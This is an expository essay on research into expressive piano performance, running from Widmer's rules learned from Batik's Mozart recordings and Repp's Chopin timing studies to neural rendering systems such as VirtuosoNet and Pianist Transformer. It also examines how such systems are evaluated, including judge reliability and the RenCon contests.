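TL2 and AS3 have the same precision, but TL2 is much more informative, because Batik detached more than half of all notes anyway.

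Batik may not have known he was doing what TL2 describes. The rule lengthens a note in the same position as the one Penel and Drake's musicians stretched to make a passage sound even. If the cause is the same, Batik could have followed the rule nearly two thousand times while hearing himself play in time. TL2 also conflicts with the Stockholm team's duration contrast rule, which shortens short notes. This might be one reason duration contrast so often fitted a Mozart performance better when inverted.

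Four of the rules together predicted almost 23% of the lengthened notes. This is a lot for so few rules, and it shows that part of what a pianist does without being able to explain it can be written down briefly and fairly accurately. Widmer's team never expected to get close to 100%, partly because musicians think in phrases as well as single notes. The other lengthened notes might depend on the phrase structure, Batik's personal taste, or something no short rule could capture, and the coverage figure doesn't distinguish between these.

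The rules also give only the direction of a change, such as lengthening a note. To decide how much to lengthen it, the program finds the three most similar notes among the examples that the rule covers and averages how much Batik lengthened them, giving more weight to the closest matches. The exact amount therefore comes from stored examples, whereas in Stockholm Frydén had set it by ear.

### Other pianists, other music

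A rule learned from one pianist playing one composer could easily reflect a personal habit, so Widmer (2002), in *Machine Discoveries*, tested the rules on Mozart performances by another pianist, Philippe Entremont, and on Chopin performances by 22 pianists. The rules remained surprisingly accurate, and some had higher precision and coverage on Chopin than on the Mozart recordings they were learned from.

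The higher precision may be less impressive than it sounds, because pianists tend to vary the timing more in Chopin. If they lengthen more notes overall, any rule for lengthening notes will be right more often. Coverage could rise simply because a piece contains many of the rhythms a rule applies to. Still, rules that described only Batik's habits would probably not have done so well with 23 other pianists.

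The rules also overlap with those from Stockholm. Widmer's *On the Potential of AI and Machine Learning for Music Performance Analysis* compares TL3 and AS3 with two of Friberg's rules for melodic leaps. The overlap supports Friberg's two rules better than another favourable verdict from Frydén would have, because it comes from a different musician and a different kind of evidence. The two projects were not completely independent, since Widmer knew the Stockholm work, and PLCG could only find rules about attributes his team had given it. The agreement also covers only when to leave a pause, not how long it should be, which the musicians who tested the Stockholm rules had disagreed about.

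### Playing phrases by analogy

Rules about neighbouring notes cannot produce a crescendo that lasts eight bars. In *Playing Mozart by Analogy* (2003), Widmer and his colleague Asmir Tobudic added a model for phrases. Like Todd, they combined simple curves for short and long phrases, but they took the shapes from Batik's playing instead of fixing them in advance.

A musicologist first marked the phrases at four levels in 16 sections of the sonatas. The program expressed the loudness of each melody note as a multiple of the average, so 1.5 means 50% louder. It then fitted a quadratic curve, y = ax² + bx + c, to the loudness over each of the longest phrases, where x runs from 0 at the start of the phrase to 1 at the end. It divided the actual loudness by the curve, fitted new curves to the result at the next level down, and repeated this through all four levels. PLCG then looked for note-level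 rules in what remained, much as Windsor and Clarke had examined their residuals. The program treated tempo in the same way.

When the program plays a new piece, it compares each phrase with the ones in its memory. It considers features such as the phrase's length, its harmonies, where its highest note falls, and whether it ends with a cadence. It finds the single closest match at the same level and copies that phrase's a, b and c. The loudness of a note is then

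loudness = r × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where r comes from the note-level rules and each f is the height of one phrase curve at that note. For example, if the four curves give 1.10, 1.05, 0.95 and 1.02, and the note-level rules give 1.08, the note will be 21% louder than average.

The phrase model consists of examples and a way of measuring similarity. Unlike the 17 rules, it includes no explicit instructions for shaping a phrase. Widmer and Tobudic considered this a serious drawback because they wanted to learn about performance from the model. It would matter less to someone who only wanted the computer to play well.

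The researchers tested the system on each section after training it on the other 15. The table shows the average squared difference from Batik's playing. For comparison, it includes a mechanical performance with constant tempo and loudness, and the phrase curves that the program fitted directly to Batik's performance, which are the closest such curves could come to it.

| | Loudness | Tempo |
|---|---|---|
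| Mechanical performance | 0.0657 | 0.0330 |
| The system's prediction | 0.0525 | 0.0329 |
| Curves fitted directly to Batik | 0.0055 | 0.0127 |
| Sections where the system beat the mechanical performance | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The system learned something about loudness but, by this measure, almost nothing about tempo. Widmer and Tobudic attribute part of the difference to the curves, which describe tempo badly. The fitted curves left 8% of the mechanical performance's error for loudness but 38% for tempo. The tempo result is poor given that the program had nearly 4,000 numbers, three for each of the 1,310 marked phrases in the 16 sections, to describe the tempo of 5,506 notes.

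But the curves can be only part of the explanation. Good enough choices of curve would have removed 62% of the tempo error, and the system removed hardly any. For loudness, it removed 20% when 92% was possible. Most of the shortfall came from the system choosing the wrong curves for new phrases. Its list of features describes a phrase very crudely, and it chose each phrase's curve without considering those it had chosen for the phrases above and below.

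Training on fast and slow sections separately raised the successes to 14 of 16 for loudness and 8 of 16 for tempo. In *Relational IBL in Classical Music*, Tobudic and Widmer (2006) replaced the list of features with a structured description of each phrase and got better predictions than from a simple nearest-neighbour method. In results that Widmer presented, this newer program beat the mechanical performance for loudness in 12 of the 16 sections, but for tempo the number was still 6.

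### A good prediction is not a good performance

These scores measure only how closely a program imitates Batik. Suppose he slows by 20% at the end of bar 4, and a program slows by 20% at the end of bar 3, where it would sound just as natural. A mechanical performance differs from his in one place, with a squared error of 0.04. The program differs in two places and has twice the total error, although most listeners would surely prefer it. *Sounding Out Reconstruction Error-Based Evaluation of Generative Models of Expressive Performance* questions the practice of scoring a model against one arbitrarily chosen human performance. The tempo results therefore show that the system could not predict Batik's tempo, but they don't show that its own sounded bad.

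Listeners gave a more favourable verdict. The team entered a performance of part of the sonata K. 280 in RENCON, a contest for computer performances held in Tokyo in September 2002, and a jury of listeners awarded it second prize. First prize went to a rule-based system that its makers had carefully tuned by hand. The result suggests that the program could play acceptably, at least for a computer in 2002. However, the entry seems to have come from the third movement, and the system's loudness had matched Batik's most closely in that movement's first section. Widmer and Tobudic report that elsewhere extreme errors sometimes followed sensible passages, and that one wrong curve could spoil an otherwise musical passage. A teacher would notice such lapses immediately, but they are hard to detect from an average error.

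A pattern in the data may also be too small to hear. Widmer's team looked for habits that distinguish famous pianists, using tempo and loudness measured from commercial recordings. They cut each performance into short segments, grouped segments with similar changes in tempo and loudness, and gave each group a letter. They then searched the resulting strings of letters for sequences that one pianist used much more than the others did. In one sequence that seemed typical of Vladimir Horowitz, the music slowed and softened, sped up briefly, then slowed again while getting louder. But when the researchers listened to the passages, they could not hear most of these patterns in such detail. The brief speeding-up usually came from a single displaced melody note, and some examples were just the joins between two sections of a piece.

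Other differences between pianists are more reliable. In tests that Widmer describes, software identified which of two pianists was playing Mozart about 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. So Batik's recordings must contain his personal style as well as whatever he shares with other good players. Testing the 17 rules on other pianists helps separate the two. The phrase model copies its curves directly from Batik, so it cannot separate the choices another good pianist would share from those that are particular to him.

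The recordings also contain no bad playing. PLCG compared notes that Batik lengthened with notes that he did not, and both kinds came from performances he was presumably happy with. Lengthening the note might have sounded fine in the 588 cases where TL2 was wrong, as might leaving it alone in the 1,894 where TL2 was right. Widmer recognised the difficulty. He wrote in 2001 that prediction error needed to be supplemented with more musical tests, but he wanted tests that avoided judging a performance's aesthetic quality. That is reasonable for a study of what pianists do, but a system that has to learn which performances are better needs those judgments, or at least examples of playing that an expert would reject.

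## Expert ratings of a Chopin étude and what measurement could explain of them

Widmer measured Batik's playing precisely but had no judgments of how good it was. Repp, who had earlier tested Clynes's pulses, measured more than a hundred recordings of one short passage of Chopin and also had judges rate how good they were. The measurements should have predicted the ratings well if timing and loudness account for most of what makes piano playing good, but they predicted them poorly.

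### Four ways of timing the same bars

Repp (1998), in *A microcosm of musical expression*, measured the timing of 115 commercial recordings, dating from 1927 to 1995, of the opening of the Étude in E major, the piece that Chapin's listeners later heard. He marked the start of every note or chord on each recording's waveform. After the upbeat, a note or chord begins on every sixteenth note, so each recording gave him 36 inter-onset intervals that would all be equal in strict time. The differences between these intervals were expressive timing, apart from small errors of measurement and finger control.

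Most of the pianists averaged between 25 and 32 beats a minute, although most editions of the piece specify 50. A computer playing at the printed tempo would be nearly twice as fast as a typical recording.

To see how many distinct timing patterns there were, Repp used *principal components analysis*. This method looks for a few basic patterns that, mixed in different proportions, come close to reproducing every pianist's timing. He first rescaled the intervals so that only the shape of the timing counted, and a slow pianist could match a fast one. If the pianists had nothing in common, each of 36 possible patterns would account for 1/36 of the variation, or 2.8%. Researchers usually count a pattern as shared if it accounts for more than that. Repp found at least four ways of timing the passage:

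- slowing down a great deal at the end of each melodic gesture, a short group of notes that belong together
- speeding up within some gestures, without slowing at the end
- holding the first downbeat for an extremely long time
- slowing down within gestures as well as between them.

Speeding up was the hardest to explain. It did not seem to come from a different view of where the gestures begin and end, so these pianists were apparently shaping the same gestures differently. Todd's rule could not produce it, because the rule slows the music at the end of every group.

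Each pianist's timing was a mixture of these patterns plus something personal, and no two were the same. The mixtures had little to do with the pianists' nationality, age or sex. Some of the variety is probably because the passage is short. Repp had earlier found that pianists' timing is more alike over longer stretches of music, because nearly everyone slows down at the main structural breaks.

He could measure from the recordings when successive notes began and how loud they were, but he could not separate the loudness of the notes within a chord. The tiny gaps between those notes were also difficult to recover, and articulation and pedalling were harder still.

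### Sixteen measurements and four judges

Repp then had four judges repeatedly rate more than 100 of the recordings for overall aesthetic quality on a 10-point scale. He described the timing and loudness of each performance with 16 variables and looked for the weighted sum that best predicted each judge's ratings. The variables explained only 9% to 18% of the variance in the ratings, depending on the judge.

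Even those figures may be too high, because a regression always finds some accidental fit. On average, 16 columns of random numbers would explain 14% of the variance in 115 ratings (16/114). Unless Repp corrected for this, his measurements may have captured almost nothing of what the judges responded to.

He also synthesised performances that differed only in their timing, which he copied from the originals. When one of the judges rated these, the timing variables explained 53% of the variance in the ratings.

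Repp concluded that the judges had based their ratings mainly on things he had not measured, such as tone, texture, or subtler aspects of timing and loudness. This is the simplest explanation. Pianists vary greatly in how they balance a melody against its accompaniment, and he did not measure that balance. The recordings were made over 68 years, so they must also have differed in sound quality, which a judge might find hard to ignore.

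Alternatively, timing may have mattered a great deal in the recordings, but its effect depended on the rest of the performance. Suppose a judge gives 8 to performances that linger with a soft tone or keep moving with a firm tone, and 4 to the other two combinations. Lingering then changes every rating by four points. However, if the four combinations are equally common, performances that linger and performances that don't both average 6, so lingering explains none of the variation in a regression. Measuring tone as well would not help if the regression only adds up separate effects. But if every performance has the same soft tone, lingering explains the ratings completely.

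The low figures could also mean that many different timings are equally good. The synthesised versions rule out the strongest form of this idea, because a judge who found every timing equally acceptable would not have preferred some of them. These versions had the same timing patterns as the recordings, so they also show that the recordings differed enough in timing to matter to a judge. Repp drew the more limited conclusion that very different patterns are acceptable in the same music if the performance has other, more important qualities.

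The synthesised versions all had the same tone, so they cannot show whether the missing factor was tone itself or the way tone combines with timing. A test that could separate the two would play the same set of timings with several tones and check whether the judge's order of preference changed. The 53% also comes from a single judge.

There is better evidence that expressive choices affect each other's value. In *On the contextual appropriateness of performance rules*, Timmers (2002) combined six pianists' performances of a Beethoven theme, joining every first half to every second half to make 36 versions. She adjusted the tempo and loudness to smooth the joins. Thirty-six listeners, nearly all professional musicians or music students, then rated how well each second half continued the first. Their ratings depended partly on how similar the halves were in features such as articulation and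 the amount of rubato, so the same playing could continue one opening well and another poorly. A list of separate measurements, each with a fixed weight, cannot represent this. Langner and Goebl (2003) make the related point that listeners take in all aspects of a performance together, while most studies have analysed one at a time.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A system that learned from complete recordings could in principle deal with either, because it would have the tone as well as the timing and would not be limited to adding up their effects. A system given only Repp's 16 numbers could not recover the tone, however flexible it was, because those numbers do not include it.

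### An average of many pianists

Repp had already tried a different way of connecting timing with quality in 1997, when he averaged the timing of a group of pianists and had a computer play the result. Wöllner (2013), in *How to quantify individuality in music performance?*, reports that experienced listeners compared these averages with versions that reproduced individual pianists' timing. All had the same notes, tone and loudness. The listeners ranked the averages higher for quality but lower for individuality, whether the pianists were students or professionals.

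Averaging keeps whatever the pianists have in common and shrinks the rest. If one pianist in ten lengthens a note by 30% and the others play it strictly, the average lengthens it by 3%. When pianists' personal departures are unrelated to each other, the combined departure in an average of 22 pianists is typically about a fifth as large as a single pianist's (1/√22). Averaging reduces both misjudgments and original ideas, which would explain both rankings. Wöllner suggests that people also prefer averages because they are easy to take in and resemble prototypes built up from experience. Averaged faces and voices are rated as more attractive too.

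In *Analysis of piano performance*, Goebl (1999) had 22 Viennese pianists play the first 21 bars of the étude on a Bösendorfer like Batik's. He averaged their loudness and the gaps between the notes of each chord as well as their timing, but had to supply the articulation and pedalling himself. He found the result acceptable and accurate but lacking in individuality, and "a bit monotonous in phrasing and tempo design". Goebl found only one dominant timing pattern among his pianists, so he was averaging performances that were already similar. An average across all of Repp's timing strategies would have to combine pianists who slow down at the end of a gesture with others who don't.

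Averaging does not improve the quality of every kind of performance. Wöllner and colleagues averaged the movements of 12 orchestral conductors, and observers found the average more conventional and less expressive than the individual conductors, and no better in quality.

These results suggest that typical timing is good timing, at least when nothing else varies. A system that learned it would avoid most serious faults, which is why a neural network trained to minimise its average error tends towards it. But the ranking for individuality shows that such a system would also lose individuality. Some pianists' departures from the average are mistakes and others are the reason people buy their recordings, and averaging does not distinguish between them.

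### How soon judges decide

At a typical tempo, the passage that Repp measured lasts only about 20 seconds. In 2007, Thompson, Williamon and Valentine tested how long listeners need to judge a performance. They played 33 people active in classical music ten recordings of two-minute preludes by Bach and Chopin, and asked them to move a cursor onto a rating scale once they had heard enough. This usually took 15 to 20 seconds. The listeners could then change their rating at any time, and the largest changes came within the first minute. Ratings tended to rise as the performance went on. In a 1973 study that Thompson and colleagues discuss, experienced judges gave much the same ratings after 90 seconds as other judges did after six minutes.

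A judge who hears 20 seconds of an étude is therefore giving something close to a first impression, and first impressions are also less consistent. Waddell, Perkins and Williamon, in *Making an Impression*, describe an experiment in which raters agreed more closely about 60-second excerpts than 20-second ones, and gave the longer ones higher marks. But they also cite evidence that judges are more consistent when they know the piece, and Repp's judges must have come to know this one very well.

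Early impressions can also outweigh later evidence. Waddell and colleagues edited recordings of Chopin so that the pianist seemed to play about one bar of the right-hand part a semitone too high. The error came in the opening seconds of some versions and when the same music returned later in others. Musicians who heard the early error gave the performance a lower final rating. Those who heard the later error lowered their rating briefly, but the error did not significantly affect their final rating. A rubric that deducted a mark for each wrong passage would penalise both versions equally.

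Asking judges for separate marks may not reveal much more about their standard. Thompson and colleagues discuss a persistent finding that judges who score technique and musicality separately do not meaningfully distinguish between them, although experienced listeners are sure that they can. Perhaps few performances are much better in one respect than in the other. Or judges may form one overall judgment and record it under several headings, in which case a model trained on the separate marks would learn little more than it would from an overall mark.

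### Running order and appearance

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels provides a natural test of whether experts judge only the playing. Its organisers draw lots for the order in which finalists play, so the order should be unrelated to their ability. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that the order affected the results, especially for pianists. Those who played first were less likely to finish near the top, while those who played on the fifth day had a better chance. *Expert Judgment vs. Public Opinion* describes a later study by Glejser and Heyndels, which found that finalists did better towards the end of the six nights and that the second of the two players each night did better than the first. Ginsburgh and Van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, also found a link between order and results in data from eleven competitions.

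Juries often disagree with audiences as well. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law (2023), in *Do experts and laypersons differ?*, compared the two at 370 editions of international competitions and found that their favourites matched only 38% of the time. Women and players from the host country were less likely to be the jury's first choice, but neither characteristic was related to winning the audience prize. Winning the audience prize predicted success in later competitions, while coming first with the jury did not. These results make it harder to treat one jury's ranking as the correct answer, but they don't show that audiences hear better than experts, since later juries might also favour performers with popular appeal.

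What judges see could explain part of the disagreement. In 2013, the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay published experiments in which people tried to pick the winner from six-second clips of a competition's top three finalists. Most participants expected sound to help more than sight, but they did best with silent video. Professional musicians did no better than novices. Even when Tsay reduced the video to moving outlines, participants picked the winner 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

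*Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) repeated the experiment with nearly all the same clips, then changed the clips and the competitors. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) used violin competition performances of the same music with similar camera work. The table shows how often participants picked the actual winner.

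| Experiment | Guessing | Sound only | Silent video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, novices | 33% | 28.8% | 46.4% | 35.4% |
| Tsay, professional musicians | 33% | 25.7% | 47.0% | 29.5% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips of winner and runner-up | 50% | 44.6% | 51.1% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and a player who went out earlier | 50% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
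| Vogt and colleagues, violinists | 33% | 35.1% | 50.5% | 38.0% |

Tsay's finding holds for her clips, and the violin experiment suggests that camera angles alone don't explain it. But it disappeared when Mehr and colleagues used other clips, and when the competitors differed more in ability, people could pick the winner only if they could hear the music. Sound seems to be a poor guide only when the players are very close in ability and the excerpt is short. These experiments also use very few competitions (four for the violinists), so one or two unusual performances can change the result considerably. In several rows, people who heard the music did worse than guessing, which is hard to explain unless the losers happened to sound better in the clips.

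The experiments also do not show that silent video reveals who plays best. An answer counted as correct if it matched the original jury's choice, and the jury had watched the finalists as well as listened to them. If stage presence influenced the jury, viewers could pick the winner by responding to it too.

Other experiments show that the effect of appearance depends on the circumstances. In *Effects of non-musical attributes and excerpt duration on ratings*, attractive women had an advantage in 25-second excerpts but not in longer ones. Waddell (2018), in *Time to Decide*, found that a pianist's mistake lowered the final rating only if he looked frustrated by it. A model that learns from sound alone would therefore receive different ratings for performances that sound identical.

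### The highest score a model could reach

An inconsistent judge limits how well any model can do, and statisticians can calculate the limit. They treat each rating as the sum of the judge's steady opinion and a random error. The *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the steady opinion, and the correlation between a judge's first and second ratings of the same performances estimates it. Since the random part is unpredictable, reliability is also the highest share of the variance that any model can explain:

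maximum R² = variance of steady opinions / total variance of ratings

Suppose a judge's ratings have a variance of 4, of which 1.6 is random. The reliability is 2.4/4, or 0.6. A model that exactly predicted the judge's steady opinion of every performance would still leave 40% of the variance unexplained. Its predictions would have a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77, with the judge's ratings, which is higher than the correlation of 0.6 between two sets of ratings the judge gave the same performances. A model can therefore predict a judge's ratings better than the judge's earlier ratings do, without evaluating performances any better than the judge does.

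Inconsistent judging alone could have held Repp's R² down to 18% only if a judge's repeated ratings correlated at just 0.18. Repp described his judges as having "reasonable reliability", which would probably not describe a correlation that low. If the correlation was 0.6, the variables explained at most 30% of the predictable variation in ratings (0.18/0.6), leaving most of the judges' consistent opinions unexplained.

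Averaging several ratings raises the limit because random errors partly cancel out. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.6, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of four has 0.86. Someone paying experts to rate performances may therefore gain more from a second rating of the same recording than from a first rating of another, particularly if the ratings are for testing a model.

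Disagreement between judges sets a separate limit on how much a model can explain. Repp's judges showed only "modest intercorrelations" in their ratings. For example, if each judge's repeated ratings correlate at 0.6 but different judges' ratings correlate at 0.3, a model that gives each performance one score for everybody can explain, on average, at most 30% of the variance in a new judge's ratings. A model that has learned that judge's preferences could explain up to 60%. The same reasoning applies to the piano teachers' ratings in NeuroPiano, a dataset that researchers have used to train models.

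Pairwise comparisons have a limit too. If seven judges in ten prefer one of two performances, a model that always picks the one most judges prefer will match a randomly chosen judge 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen judges will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other may have learned nothing beyond the majority view.

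Judges can be reliable and still be wrong. A jury that always marks the first finalist down is consistent, and a model that knew the running order could use it to predict the ratings better without learning anything about music. Other biases are reactions to something audible in the recording. If musicians mark a performance down more for a wrong note in the opening bars than for the same wrong note later, a model trained on their ratings will predict them better by doing the same.

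## Neural networks that imitate pianists, and the 2025 rendering contest

Like Widmer's programs, most neural networks that play expressively learn from recordings matched to scores, with no information about how good anyone thought the playing was. But they shape every note instead of only the melody, and they generally don't need a musicologist to mark the phrases. It was hard to tell which of them played best because RenCon, the contest that compared such systems, lapsed between 2013 and 2025.

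### Matching recordings to scores

The training data begin as pairs of files, a score and a recording from a piano with sensors. An alignment program matches each played note to a written one, which is difficult because pianists make slips and don't always play the notes of a chord in the same order. For their system Peransformer, He, Zeng and Wang (2025) threw out any recording in which more than 6% of the notes had no match or more than 3% of the matched pairs differed in pitch. This left about 90% of the recordings, or 74 hours of playing.

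The network takes the score as input and predicts a few numbers for each note, namely the time since the previous note, how long to hold the key, the velocity and sometimes the position of the pedal. Training compares these numbers with what the pianist did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After training, the network can predict these numbers for a new score. Widmer's rule-learning program used only a note's immediate surroundings, but a modern network can process hundreds of notes at once, so it can learn long patterns, such as a gradual build-up to a climax, that nobody has defined for it.

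Systems differ in how much of the score they use. Some use the time signature, the bar lines and markings such as "crescendo". Others, including Peransformer, use little more than the pitch, start and end of each note. This makes them easier to use in music software, where a composer often has no proper score, but the network has to infer where the beats are.

### How squared error produces an average

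The simplest way to measure the difference between the network's numbers and the pianist's is squared error, but it has a serious drawback when there are several good ways to play the same notes. Suppose one pianist stretches the first beat of a bar by 30% and plays the second strictly, while another does the reverse. The two versions are equally common in the training data, and nothing in the score shows which pianist is playing. The table gives the total squared error for four possible predictions.

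| Predicted stretch (first beat, second beat) | Error against first pianist | Error against second pianist | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 0% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0%, 30% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0%, 0% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 15%, 15% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The best prediction stretches both beats by 15%, which neither pianist did. The bar lasts as long as in either recording but no longer emphasises one beat. Strictly even playing scores exactly as well as copying one of the pianists, so this way of training does not favour a real interpretation over a mechanical one.

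The same thing happens with any number of pianists. If y is what a randomly chosen pianist does and c is the network's prediction, then

average squared error = variance of y + (c − mean of y)²

The network cannot change the variance, so it does best by making c equal to the mean.

He and colleagues observed this when they trained one version of Peransformer on squared error alone. It had the lowest errors of all their versions for loudness and note length. But they found that its output resembled the plain score more than the pianist's playing, and varied less in tempo, articulation and loudness than the full system's. They describe such output as "in the middle" of the human performances but not necessarily like any of them.

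An average of many performances can still sound good. In *Probing the underlying principles of dynamics in piano performances*, Jones and Friberg had 20 pianists play 30 melodies and averaged the loudness of each note across the pianists. The loudness patterns of any two pianists correlated at only 0.29 on average, yet when Jones and Friberg listened to the averages, they found that all 30 made musical sense and that no note stood out as wrong. Repp similarly found that listeners rated averaged timing highly for quality.

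Averaging keeps the habits their pianists shared, such as playing higher notes louder. It does more harm when pianists choose between alternatives, as in the example above, because the midpoint may be one no good player would choose. Jones and Friberg also exaggerated the averaged loudness before listening to it, which partly reversed the flattening.

### Committing to one interpretation

To avoid the average, a system has to choose one plausible performance and follow it throughout. VirtuosoNet, a Korean system from 2019, does this with a *conditional variational autoencoder*. During training, an extra network compresses the pianist's performance into a short list of numbers, called a code. The main network then receives both the score and the code. In the example, the code can record which beat the pianist stretched, so predicting 15% for both no longer has any advantage. Training also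 keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. For a new score with no recorded performance to encode, the program draws a code at random from that distribution and uses it to generate the performance.

A short code cannot record everything the pianist did, and the network will still average whatever the code leaves out. That may be why VirtuosoNet's playing is rather flat. In *Disentangling Score Content and Performance Style for Joint Piano Rendering and Transcription*, Zeng, Zhao and Wang (2025) measured how much velocity varied from note to note and found a variance of 179 for human pianists but only 56 for VirtuosoNet. The variance was 326 for DExter, a 2024 system, but listeners heard this as unstable loudness rather than greater expression.

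Zeng and colleagues built a system that also uses a code for the style of a performance, and a second model that suggests a suitable code from the score. Its velocity variance was 200, fairly close to the human figure. Eleven trained musicians rated its playing above that of VirtuosoNet and DExter. A classifier given the code for a performance identified the composer 77% of the time and the pianist 42%, so much of what the system had learned as style was how pianists in general play Bach or Scriabin.

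YQX+, one of the 2025 contest entries, uses *flow matching*. It starts with random numbers in place of the timing and loudness of each note, and moves them in small steps until they form a performance. In training, engineers take a real performance and a random starting point, pick a point on the straight line between them, and have the network predict the direction to the performance. This training uses squared error too, but measures it on the predicted direction. At the beginning, either pianist's version could be the destination, so the best step is towards their average. As the numbers move, they come closer to one version than the other, and the best direction turns towards that version. The program usually ends near something a pianist might have played.

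Peransformer adds a *discriminator*, a second network trained to distinguish human performances from the system's own. The first network is trained to produce performances that the discriminator classifies as human, while also keeping its squared error low. An average that no pianist would play is easy to recognise as artificial, so this training discourages it. However, the discriminator is not trained to distinguish good playing from bad. It also works poorly by itself. When He and colleagues removed the squared error, the tempo became unstable and the loudness changed suddenly.

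### Learning from 100,000 hours of piano music

You, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Pianist Transformer*, use an *autoregressive* model, which builds up a performance one value at a time, as a language model builds up a text. It represents each note by eight values: pitch, time since the previous note, velocity, length, and four readings of the pedal. For each of them, the network outputs a probability for every possible value instead of a single best guess. The times alone have 5,000 possible values, one for each millisecond. The program draws a value according to these probabilities and takes it into account when predicting the next one:

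P(first beat, second beat) = P(first beat) × P(second beat, given the first)

In the example, the program has an even chance of stretching the first beat. If it does, it plays the second in strict time, because no recording in the data stretches both. The program takes the pitches from the score, so it cannot play wrong notes.

The system also gets around the shortage of recordings aligned with scores. You et al. estimate that about 100 hours exist, compared with more than 100,000 hours of unaligned piano files, many of which are recordings that software has transcribed into notes. They first hid 30% of the values in the unaligned files and trained the network to restore them, which doesn't require a score. They then trained it on aligned pairs to turn a written piece into a performance.

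The first stage made a large difference. You et al. compared how often each system used particular velocities, note lengths and so on with how often pianists did. Lower scores mean a closer match. The network scored 0.16 with the first stage and 0.41 without it, while VirtuosoNet scored 0.28 and one pianist compared with the others scored 0.04. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first tenth of the data, since a network trained on a billion values restored the hidden ones almost as well as one trained on ten billion.

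This measure does not depend on where in the piece each value occurs. A program could randomly shuffle all the velocities in a pianist's performance and still get a perfect score for velocity. A good result shows that the system uses a humanlike mixture of values, but not that it puts the loud notes in the right places.

### Closeness to a recording

Researchers more often measure a system's error against a human recording note by note, as Widmer's team did. This accounts for where the loud notes are, but it rewards averaging. If pianists' choices vary independently around an average with variance v, the expected squared difference is 2v between two pianists but only v between a pianist and the average. A system that reproduced the average perfectly would therefore have half the expected squared error of a real pianist.

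Something similar appears in the comparison by He and colleagues, who measured each version against several recordings of the same piece and kept the closest match. The graph version of VirtuosoNet in the table is closely related to the one described above.

| Version | Timing error | Loudness error |
|---|---|---|
| Score played exactly as written | 0.0197 | 799 |
| Peransformer | 0.0210 | 234 |
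| VirtuosoNet (graph version) | 0.0102 | 137 |
| Another human pianist | 0.0071 | 169 |

VirtuosoNet's loudness matched the recordings more closely than another pianist's did. By this measure, it controls loudness better than a person does, which is hard to believe. Using several recordings as references helps a system that plays like one of those pianists, but not one that finds a good interpretation none of them used.

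*Sounding Out Reconstruction Error-Based Evaluation of Generative Models of Expressive Performance* tests the method directly. The researchers made artificial performances by adding random variation to the average of several pianists. They adjusted the variation until the error measure was no better than chance at telling these from real performances. More than 250 people then heard pairs of performances and tried to pick the real one. They were right 68% of the time when the variation was in tempo and 62% when it was in articulation, so they heard faults that the measure missed. But when the researchers increased the variation in loudness until the measure was right 90% of the time, listeners were right only 51% of the time.

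In a second experiment, covering 33 pieces, the random performances were cruder. Even so, in 14% of comparisons the random tempo was closer to the reference recording than a real expert's tempo was. For one Beethoven movement, the figure was 88%. A developer who tested a system on that movement could easily conclude that random tempo was better than a pianist's.

The measure has some value, since most comparisons came out right and He and colleagues got similar results from listeners. Sixty people rated one-minute clips from five pieces. They judged Peransformer's timing no more expressive than the plain score's, which agrees with the errors in the table. They rated the loudness of Peransformer and VirtuosoNet about as highly as a pianist's, but preferred the pianist overall. However, the researchers had discarded any response that rated the plain score above the human performance, so the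 test could not have found that listeners preferred strict playing.

### A test in which the machine matched the pianists

A listening test by You and colleagues produced a more striking result. Participants heard roughly the first 15 seconds of six pieces, each in five versions: Pianist Transformer's, two by versions of VirtuosoNet, the plain score and a human recording. Of the 57 participants, 39 passed the attention checks. Pianist Transformer received 32.7% of first-place votes and the human recordings 30.8%. Listeners clearly ranked Pianist Transformer above both versions of VirtuosoNet and the plain score. Its average rank did not differ significantly from that of the human recordings (p = 0.21).

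The researchers also played every listener the same clip twice, as if it were two different performances. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.38 for rhythm, 0.35 for articulation, 0.16 for dynamics and 0.13 for how human the playing sounded. Somebody who rated the clip much higher than other listeners did the first time often did not do so the second time. Individual ratings were therefore very noisy, though the listeners may still have been able to tell good performances from bad.

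You and colleagues argue that the noise makes their findings more convincing, because a preference had to be strong to show through it. This is a fair argument about the comparisons with VirtuosoNet and the plain score, but noise could also hide a real difference between Pianist Transformer and the pianists. The result is good evidence that Pianist Transformer's openings are pleasant and much better than older systems', but weaker evidence that they are as good as a pianist's.

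Fifteen seconds is also too short to show whether a system can shape a whole piece. More than a quarter of the listeners had no musical training, and only 15% had more than ten years of it. The researchers acknowledge that the 100,000 hours may have included some of the test pieces. When they changed the key and speed of the test scores, the system's output stayed just as close to human playing, which makes simple memorisation unlikely. RenCon used a newly written piece, which is a better test.

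### The return of RenCon

RenCon began in 2002 as a kind of Turing test for musical expression. Over the next eleven years the organisers held ten contests, mostly with music by Chopin or Mozart, and usually separated systems that worked alone from those that a person assisted. *RenCon 2025* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest then disappeared just as machine learning was advancing rapidly.

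After that, most developers tested their own systems with their own methods. Worrall, Yin and Collins (2024), in *Comparative evaluation in the wild*, looked at four such listening studies. Each study had between 11 and 40 participants, and most played excerpts of about 30 seconds. Two used ratings and two used pairwise comparisons. None included a standard system that would have allowed comparisons between studies.

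Nine systems competed in the 2025 contest, held at a music technology conference in Daejeon, South Korea. In the online round, entrants chose two of four set pieces (by Handel, Beethoven, Rachmaninoff and Amy Beach) and added one of their own choice. Twenty-four people rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them, and the organisers gave more weight to ratings from people who considered themselves more expert.

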